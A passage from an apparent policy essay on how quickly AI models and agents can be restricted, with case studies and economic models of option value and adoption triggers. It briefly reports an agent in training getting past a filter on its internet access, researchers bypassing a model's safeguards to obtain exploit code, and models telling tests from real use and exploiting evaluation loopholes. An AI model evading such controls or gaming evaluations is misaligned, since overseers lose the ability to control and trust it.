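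Around the end of November, Anthropic delayed a model at an even earlier stage, moving pre-training, the long first phase of training, from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no security or safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He gave no dollar figure but pointed out that leading US developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay halves the lead of a company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival.

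Both companies bore the consequences of their own decisions and could reverse them at any time. This fits the dilemma but supports it only weakly, because restricting a model that has no users can't disrupt any.

OpenAI's other pause that September followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the announcement, read literally, covered every agent running on those models, including customers' agents. The press mostly treated it as a pause in training, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It remains unclear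 whether paying customers lost anything and whether the pause has ended. If customers did lose tool use, this pause came closer to a withdrawal of agents than the suspension of any single model did.

### Claude Fable 5, three days after release

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order covering both, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House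 Talks* (2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

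The order took effect immediately and applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A planner who wants to restrict agents for one group of users should first find out whether suppliers can identify that group.

Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been in wide use for only three days, so few customers can have reorganised their work around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available as substitutes. The software company Notion disabled Fable 5 in its product and switched customers' custom agents to the older Claude Opus 4.8 (IsDown, *Outage in Notion*, 2026). Customers of Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes requests on to AI models, were worse off because their requests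 to Fable 5 failed (IsDown, *Outage in Netlify*, 2026). IsDown, which collects outage notices, classed both incidents as minor.

The government granted the first exemptions on 26 June, after two weeks, letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, was still unavailable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

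To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8, which makes the restored model slightly less useful to customers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) cites a Forbes report, which it could not confirm, that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June.

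That same month the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Limiting who can get a new model is much less disruptive than recalling one, because no one loses a model they already use.

### Claude in the US government

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. This account of the government's attempt to remove it draws mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, in March 2025 and awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that July.

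The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

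Anthropic therefore had three days' warning and most agencies had none, but the agencies still moved very fast. That same day, the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude. On 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", though it would have learned more by asking before the decision.

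The Pentagon took about seven months to restrict Anthropic's products. In early March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military organisations 180 days to remove them from all their systems. She told them to start with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. An observer quoted by The Star expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because contractors might struggle to prove that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

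Davies allowed for exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Firstpost, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). CBS News reported that only Davies could approve exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities. It is unclear how many she approved.

The military depended on Claude at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran, and that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing them.

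Hegseth's six months ended on 27 August, and Davies's original 180 days ended on 2 September. On 2 April, Davies moved the deadline to 29 September by restarting the 180 days in a second memo, which Breaking Defense (2026) obtained. The two memos are almost identical, except that in the second Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The reason was probably legal. On 26 March Lin had temporarily blocked the designation and the orders of 27 February. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that she delayed the effect of her ruling by seven days to allow an appeal. The ruling was therefore due to take effect on 2 April, the date on the second memo. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means, so Davies could reissue the instruction without relying on the blocked designation. If that is what happened, 27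 of the 33 days of slippage came from the litigation, not from the difficulty of removing Claude.

Lin went further in August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. In a parallel case on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation the Pentagon had made under a different rule. That ruling let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work, but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson then confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

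Most public statements about the cost concern companies. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company made this forecast while in litigation, and Lin's injunction blocked the measures after a month. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of their members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government and did not know which rules applied to products that already contained work done with Claude.

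Much of that confusion came from how Hegseth announced the ban. In court the government conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It also conceded that the designation did not stop them from using Claude to write software for national-security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Companies that had rushed to remove Claude completely had paid for more removal work than the designation required.

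Officials can also easily overlook contractors' losses when they weigh costs. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the military's needs in wartime against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk). That comparison left out the many firms that had built products on Claude.

While agencies were removing Claude, the government was talking to Anthropic about its newest model, Mythos. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it in April, and took this as evidence that officials did not see the company as a saboteur. The deployments also suggest that parts of the government thought they would lose something important without Anthropic's best model, even though Hegseth had said in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

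### OpenAI's models in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had bought models from OpenAI for nearly four years when the rocket company SpaceX acquired it in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. It said it could not be confident that a company run by Elon Musk would keep to its terms, and that it would supply no new models in the meantime. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026).

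Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that, after four years, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, and a small share of traffic can include important work. Still, Cursor had always let customers choose between models from several companies, and within hours Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

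Customers who wanted to keep OpenAI's models could connect their own OpenAI account and pay separately. That would cover chat and some agent requests, but not the background agents and automations that run without a person watching, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Anyone who had handed whole tasks to those features would have to switch to another model and check that the results were still good enough. Cursor was negotiating with OpenAI after the announcement, and it is unclear whether the cut-off went ahead on 12 November.

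### How the cases compare

| Restriction | Who depended on the model | Notice | Time to take effect | Exemptions | Who bore the cost | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, before release | No public users | None needed | Immediate | None known | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next model, before training | Nobody | None needed | Immediate | None known | Anthropic | Training due to start in January |
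| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after release | Very many people, for three days | None | Within a day | Some US organisations, for Mythos 5, after 14 days | Customers and Anthropic | Yes, after 18 days, with a stricter filter |
| Claude in civilian agencies | Agency staff and contractors | None for most | From hours to about a week in the fastest agencies | None known | Agencies, contractors and Anthropic | Blocked by a court after a month; how many agencies resumed use is unclear |
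| Claude in the Pentagon, in use since 2024 | Military staff and contractors, including in combat operations | Six months | About seven months | Possible for mission-critical work | The Pentagon, contractors and Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, after nearly four years | About 5% of user traffic | 76 days | Due on 12 November; outcome unclear | Customers could use their own accounts for some features | Cursor and its customers | Unclear |

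How long a restriction takes seems to depend more on how deeply people rely on the model and how easily they can replace it than on how many people use it or for how long. Anthropic needed no more than a day to cut off a model available to hundreds of millions of people, while the Pentagon, with far fewer users, needed months. Cursor had been OpenAI's customer for longer than the military had used Claude, yet it could apparently manage without OpenAI's models.

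The most useful comparison is between civilian agencies and the Pentagon, because both were removing the same company's product on the same president's order. The political conflict affected both, so it can't easily explain why the civilian agencies took days and the Pentagon took months. The Pentagon's greater dependence on the product is one possible explanation, though there are others.

The Pentagon may have taken seven months because it had been given six. An organisation with a distant deadline has little reason to finish early, so the work may have required less time. However, Trump allowed a phase-out because agencies such as the Pentagon were using Anthropic's products "at various levels", so the deadline itself partly reflected dependence on those products.

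The models also ran in different places. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model. It could not shut down or alter a Claude model already deployed on the Pentagon's systems, so staff there had to remove it themselves. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new Claude model before approving it for operations, and would presumably want to test a competitor's model too. Collingridge would count these arrangements as part of entrenchment, but a planner can measure them separately and may be able to change them.

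Most of the documented financial losses have more to do with the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon than with the difficulty of removing Claude. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the Pentagon had accepted, it would still have had to replace and test its systems, but contractors with no military use for Claude would have had no reason to drop it. Lin said in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". Hegseth's wider ban added costs beyond those of replacing Claude at the Pentagon.

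The cases give some support to Collingridge's claim that restrictions take longer as dependence grows, but very little evidence about how much more expensive they become. Nobody appears to have published figures for the work lost to any of these restrictions, and lost work was the largest item in the refund desk estimate. The civilian agencies that removed Claude in days may have lost very little work or a great deal.

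The table also covers only six cases, with very different motives: safety worries, a feared security flaw, a quarrel over contract terms and distrust of a customer's new owner. These cases may be easier than average, because governments and companies are less likely to attempt a restriction that they expect to be ruinous. The most entrenched uses of AI are therefore probably missing from the table.

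None of these restrictions is known to have begun because an adoption signal reached a set value, so the cases are evidence of how long implementation takes, but not of the rest of the response time.

Every restriction on a model already in use also left other AI models available. Notion could move its customers to Opus 4.8, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors, so software could keep doing the work in both cases. The Pentagon took seven months to drop one supplier while others were ready to replace it. Giving the same work back to people would probably take longer.

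## Deciding whether to restrict early or wait for evidence

If restricting agents late would be as slow as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, a planner may want to hold agents back now, on weak evidence, before firms depend on them. But nearly every useful technology becomes entrenched, and a government that held all of them back for that reason would give up a great deal. The decision also depends on how much people will learn in the meantime and whether they can learn it without wide use.

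### What an open choice is worth

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open by studying whether to develop wilderness. Suppose a government can build on a wild valley or leave it alone, and doesn't yet know how much people will value the valley in future. If it waits, it can still build next year, but if it builds, it can't restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more gives preservation an extra value, which a planner will miss by ignoring that chance. They called it quasi-option value, which many people now shorten to option value. The argument applies even to a government that doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average result.

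The OECD lists three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If nobody can resolve the uncertainty, delay gains nothing.

Wide adoption of agents is like building on the valley, though less final, because firms can withdraw agents at some expense. The higher the control cost, the stronger the case for limiting adoption while people learn. Firms have a similar reason to wait, since a firm that can't recover the money it spends on agents may do well to hold off until it knows more. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the idea from conservation relates to the option value that the economists Dixit and Pindyck found in business investment. But a firm will weigh only its own losses, so it will usually wait less time than the public would want.

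Restricting agents early also means losing the work they would have done if they had turned out to be safe. The restriction may also be hard to undo. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, as when people invest in equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A firm that builds a costly manual process to comply with a rule can't get that money back if the government repeals the rule.

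Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the choice between these risks the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks comes slowly, so policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The evidence dilemma adds entrenched rules to Collingridge's worry about entrenched technology. For example, some current rules apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which such rules may miss.

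Even the prospect of a rule can discourage useful work. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

The form of a restriction affects how hard it is to lift. The US government's order on Claude Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. A law would probably last much longer if an agency enforced it and companies profited from compliance work.

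### A two-period example

Suppose a regulator must decide how widely firms may use a new kind of agent in the first of two periods. Wide use yields a benefit of 10 per period. The agents have a 0.2 probability of being harmful, and if they are, wide use also does harm of 40 per period. The regulator could instead allow a pilot a fifth of the size, which yields a benefit of 2 per period and does harm of 8 per period if the agents are harmful.

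Either way, everyone knows after the first period whether the agents are harmful. If they are, the regulator withdraws them, which costs R (the control cost, £896,250 for the refund desk) after wide use and 0.2R after a pilot. If the agents are safe, wide use continues, or the pilot expands to wide use.

The expected value of wide use is:

1. 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 in the first period
2. 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second period, from the case in which the agents are safe
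3. minus 0.2 × R, from the case in which the regulator has to withdraw them

The total is 10 − 0.2R. The expected value of the pilot is:

1. 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4 in the first period
2. 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second period, because a successful pilot expands
3. minus 0.2 × 0.2R = 0.04R for withdrawal

The pilot's total is 8.4 − 0.04R, which is greater than the 10 − 0.2R from wide use when R is greater than 10. The regulator should therefore start with a pilot if the loss from withdrawal after wide use would be greater than one period's benefit. Wide use is better in the first period alone, at 2 against 0.4, so the pilot can be better overall only because withdrawal after it causes a smaller loss.

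If R is above 30, the regulator won't withdraw the agents even if they are harmful. Leaving them in wide use for the second period loses 30 (40 of harm minus 10 of benefit), and withdrawing them would lose more. This is Collingridge's late stage, in which people know about the harm and put up with it. The regulator would also leave a harmful pilot in place, which would lose 6. So neither value falls further once R reaches 30.

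| R | Wide use | Pilot that reveals the state | Pilot that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 30 or more | 4 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

The last column shows what happens if the pilot is too small to teach the regulator anything. The regulator enters the second period still believing that the agents are harmful with probability 0.2, so it still expects wide use to be worth 2 and allows it. The pilot is then worth 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, which is less than wide use at every value of R, because the regulator gives up most of the first period's benefit without learning anything. A pilot could easily be too small to reveal a harm that appears only when thousands of firms' agents deal with one another.

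If R is 20, a pilot is better than wide use as long as the pilot has at least about a 70% chance of revealing the state. If R is 30 or more, a one-in-three chance is enough.

Now suppose the pilot goes well, but there is a probability *q* that the regulator can't lift the restriction. Industry rivals might defend it, for example, or the legislature might be busy. The agents then stay at pilot scale and yield 2 in the second period instead of 10. This lowers the pilot's value by 0.8 × *q* × 8, or 6.4*q*, and R must now exceed 10 + 40*q* for the pilot to be the better choice. If *q* is a quarter, R must exceed 20. If *q* is more than a half, the pilot is the worse choice however expensive withdrawal is. An expiry date would help, because the restriction would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

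The example can also show how weak the evidence of harm may be before a restriction stops making sense. With the original assumptions, but with a different probability of harm:

- Above one in four, the pilot is better even if withdrawal costs nothing, because wide use loses money on average in the first period.
- Below one in seven, wide use is better however much withdrawal costs.
- Between the two, the answer depends on R.

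So entrenchment justifies acting on weak evidence only within a range, and its width depends on how long the harm would last. In this example, a harmful technology can do damage for only one more period after people discover that it is harmful. If the damage could continue for ten periods, the lower limit of the range would fall from one in seven to about 3%. A planner who fears lasting harm can therefore act on much weaker evidence than one who expects the harm to end by itself.

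### How people learn changes the best pace

The pilot in the example is useful only because the regulator learns from it. Suppose a laboratory could find out in one period whether the agents were harmful, without anyone using them. If firms used agents at a scale *s*, where 1 is wide use and 0 is none, the expected value would be 8 + *s*(2 − 0.2R). When R is below 10, the regulator should allow wide use. When R is above 10, it should allow no use, not even a pilot, until the laboratory has finished. The best pace of adoption therefore depends on how regulators learn about harm, and economists who have modelled the problem disagree largely because they make different assumptions about this.

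Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology's risks as time passes, regardless of how many use it. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. If one does happen, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after finding that it harms learning.

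In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology once

today's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss if the sector can't switch back)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector would be unable to switch back. If η were zero, every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. When η is positive, the sectors with the least to lose should go first. Others follow, slowly at first and then faster, as years without a disaster lower μ.

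Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance of a disaster that would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the adopting sectors would be unable to switch back, and annual damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60. Adoption should be slower for a better technology in this model because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities.

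These times are long mainly because learning is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster took two years on average to appear instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in under 12 years in the slower-growth case. Many of agents' faults probably appear faster than that, so the 40-year figure is a poor guide to how long firms should take to adopt them. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are.

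Acemoglu and Lensman's results about firms depend less on these numbers. Firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because a use that is dangerous for the public can be safe and profitable for the firm. A tax could correct this, but it would usually have to differ between sectors, and officials may not know enough to set it. Under a simpler rule, a "regulatory sandbox", sectors with low potential harm adopt freely and the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this can improve on having no regulation. A regulator might let agents book meetings but delay their use in decisions about benefits or medical treatment.

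Gans makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the probability of discovering a harm equals the share of full adoption in the first period. If firms use harmful agents at a fifth of full scale, the chance that anybody discovers the harm is only one in five. Under this assumption, the pilot in the example above is worth 3.6 − 0.008R, which is never more than wide use is worth. The pilot did better earlier because the example assumed that a fifth of full use was enough to reveal any harm with certainty.

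Gans then compares adoption that people can undo at no cost with adoption that they can't undo at all. In the example with a benefit of 10, a harm of 40 and no discounting of the future, a regulator should allow full use of a reversible technology as long as the probability of harm is below 40%. Without the chance to learn, the threshold would be 25%. So when agents are easy to remove, even a pessimistic regulator can sensibly allow rapid adoption as a way to look for harm.

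If adoption is irreversible, full use is best only when the probability of harm is at most one in seven. At 20%, the regulator should allow about two-thirds of full use, and at 27% a bit less than half. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow full use at 20% and none at 27%. Irreversibility therefore makes an optimist more careful, while the chance to learn makes a pessimist bolder. (These figures come from maximising the expected value that Gans sets out, because the January 2024 manuscript misprints two of its solutions.)

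Whether agents fit Gans's assumption or Acemoglu and Lensman's depends on the kind of harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work when a product behaves the same in the laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials do. Such tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A test can show that an agent leaks passwords, but it can hardly show how a profession would change after ten years of delegating work to agents.

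Testing has also become less reliable at detecting some of the harms it should catch. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A pilot in a real workplace might avoid part of this problem, but an agent could also behave differently in a closely watched pilot.

If agents are already common abroad, a cautious government can restrict them at home and still learn what goes wrong. Gans points out that this encourages each country to leave the experiment to others, so the world may learn too little. Evidence from abroad helps only if the harm shows up there and someone reports it.

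In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period, and it learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The firm takes more risk than society would like, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or how eager it is to scale up, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

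Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" is such a rule. The regulator caps scale in each period and uses the evidence so far to decide how much to raise the cap in the next. Firms pay no tax below the cap and can't go above it. For example, a regulator might let agents make at most 5% of a country's benefits decisions in the first year. The cap could rise to 15% if appeals uncovered few errors, but it would stay at 5% if they uncovered many.

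The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm will often operate at the cap. If it stays below, it has seen some reason for caution, and because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, that reason also justifies caution from society's point of view. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out what the firm knows.

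Of the rules that give this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. This helps in practice because firms that expect a regulator to back down will act on that expectation. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower growth can allow time for safety research or new institutions, and that their result still holds when it does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the scale of a technology's adoption can never fall, so their model can't show when to withdraw agents. This assumption is too strong for many current uses of AI, since some US agencies removed Claude within days, although they could turn to other AI models. It may be close to true where no trained people remain to take the work back. A regulator who could lower the cap later would probably want to set it higher at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be and how to monitor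 and enforce it, which would be difficult for software that firms can adopt so quickly.

| Model | How people learn | Can adopters go back? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes, regardless of use | Some can't | Adopt slowly at first, starting with the least harmful sectors |
| Gans | Only from use | Always in one case, never in the other | If adopters can go back, adopt fast unless harm is likely; if they can't, adopt partly unless harm is very unlikely |
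| Koh and Sanguanmoo | From use and as time passes | Never | Cap the scale of use and raise the cap as evidence allows |

None of these models uses data on agents, so a regulator can't use them to choose a number. They are more useful for deciding which facts to collect. Before restricting agents early, a regulator should know roughly how much it would cost to withdraw them once they are widely used, and whether a small trial would reveal the feared harm.

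### The argument over evidence

The political argument over AI regulation is partly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a broad group who want more evidence first. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that nobody has the past data to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, and that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates.

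That last objection also applies to the two-period example, which needs a probability of harm. Collingridge would have agreed that nobody can supply one. But a regulator who leaves agents alone also relies on a guess about that probability, because wide use is the better choice only if harm is fairly unlikely or agents are easy to withdraw. A regulator who can't name a single probability can still ask whether it is likely to be above or below one in seven, or whichever threshold fits the case.

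Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, makes the best-known general case for waiting in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, because policies designed around worst cases prevent the best outcomes. In his view, society can deal with any problems after they appear, through liability law, consumer protection and changes in people's habits.

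The lost benefits that worry Thierer are real but easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the people who would have gained. Policymakers also tend to get more blame for harms they allowed than for benefits they prevented. In the example, the agents are safe four times out of five, and in those cases running only a pilot loses 8 in the first period. But Thierer's position depends on society being able to fix problems later at a reasonable cost. The example supports his position when R is low, but lead in petrol is a difficult case for it because the remedy came decades after the warnings.

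Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A long run of success can hide the risk of a rare disaster, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions and was destroyed on its tenth. If an agent has paid invoices correctly for a year, that is some evidence that it is safe, but very little evidence of what it would do in a situation it has never faced.

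Much of the evidence also comes from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues compare current demands for proof with how industries delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They note that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had industry ties that the article didn't list. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

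That article's main demand, for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, fits well with option value because it suggests a lower standard for measures that governments can easily drop. Casper and colleagues make a related distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for instance by making them register models, report incidents or document how they would shut a system down. They allow that a lack of understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. So the two sides could agree on a good deal, such as compulsory incident reports now and high standards of proof for a permanent ban.

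Casper and colleagues answer two objections to such rules. The first is that paperwork burdens developers. They reply that the burden is much lighter than that of substantive regulation and that large developers have already promised to do some of this work. This reply is weaker for small firms that build agents on someone else's model. The second objection is that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. That reply assumes policymakers read the evidence fairly, but a long list of minor incidents could alarm them more than it should.

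The two-period example gives a rough value for reporting rules. Suppose that wide use reveals nothing unless firms have to report incidents. Wide use without reports is worth 2 in each period, or 4 in total. With reports it is worth 10 − 0.2R, so the reports add 6 − 0.2R. If withdrawal costs nothing (R = 0), they add 6. If R is 10, they add 4, and the regulator should accept any paperwork that costs less than that. If R is 30, they add nothing to the decision on withdrawal, because the regulator would leave the agents in place whatever the reports showed.

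## Calculating the adoption level at which a trigger must fire

Incident reports help a regulator only if it can still act on them, so a plan that waits for evidence needs a latest point for acting. This point should be a level of adoption and not a date, because nobody knows in advance how fast agents will spread. A planner can find it by working backwards:

1. Choose the restriction.
2. Set its ceiling, the adoption level above which the restriction would cost more than those responsible are willing to bear.
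3. Estimate the response time.
4. Fit a growth rate to past values of the adoption signal.
5. Work out how far adoption will rise during the response time, and set the trigger that far below the ceiling.

The ceiling is a judgement, but planners can base it on things they can count. Suppose a country has 1,000 online shops like the one with the refund desk, and each would need 30 clerks from outside if it lost its agents. If the labour market can supply 18,000 clerks within eight weeks, the country can manage a general withdrawal as long as no more than 600 shops (60%) use agents. Above that, some shops would find nobody to hire. A government might still accept late refunds and set the ceiling at 70%, or decide that 600 shops hiring in a panic is already too many. A milder restriction, such as making a clerk approve every refund above £100, would require fewer clerks, so its ceiling would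 be higher.

### How flood planners use triggers

Planners who deal with rising seas face a similar problem, because flood defences take years to build and nobody knows how fast the water will rise. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) propose a method for such cases and try it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They count Collingridge among their forerunners because he wanted decisions to stay correctable.

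For each possible measure, the planner works out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objectives, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its adaptation tipping point. The measure's "sell-by date" is when those conditions arrive, which depends on how the climate and the economy develop. In the Dutch case, the existing water management system would last for about 30 years, and improvements to it would add about ten. The planner then draws a map of which measures could follow which, marking the tipping points at which the plan has to switch to another measure.

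Officials carry out some measures at once and hold back the rest until something they monitor reaches a trigger, as in a plan for agents. Haasnoot and colleagues need the timing to be only roughly right, such as an estimate of 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. They also accept that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and they heavily simplified the Dutch case.

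Planners in New Zealand have developed the idea by separating three levels. The highest is the threshold a community never wants to cross. Below it is the trigger, and below that is an early warning, which the planners call a signal. According to Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), officials review whether the plan is still meeting its objectives when the early warning is reached, and start the next action when the trigger is reached.

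One New Zealand design for coastal flooding sets the threshold at five floods in ten years of a size that now has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The trigger is five floods in ten years of a smaller size, which now has a 5% chance, and the early warning uses a still smaller size, with an 18% chance. Smaller floods can serve as a warning because they become common before large ones do. But the designers had only medium confidence, about 50%, that the trigger would come before the threshold. Using a smaller flood size for the trigger would have made a late response less likely, but a community might then move away from the coast decades too soon. Setting a trigger for agents involves the same trade-off between the risk of acting too late and the risk of acting unnecessarily.

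### The formula

For agents, the ceiling takes the place of the flood threshold. We still have to work out how far below the ceiling to set the trigger.

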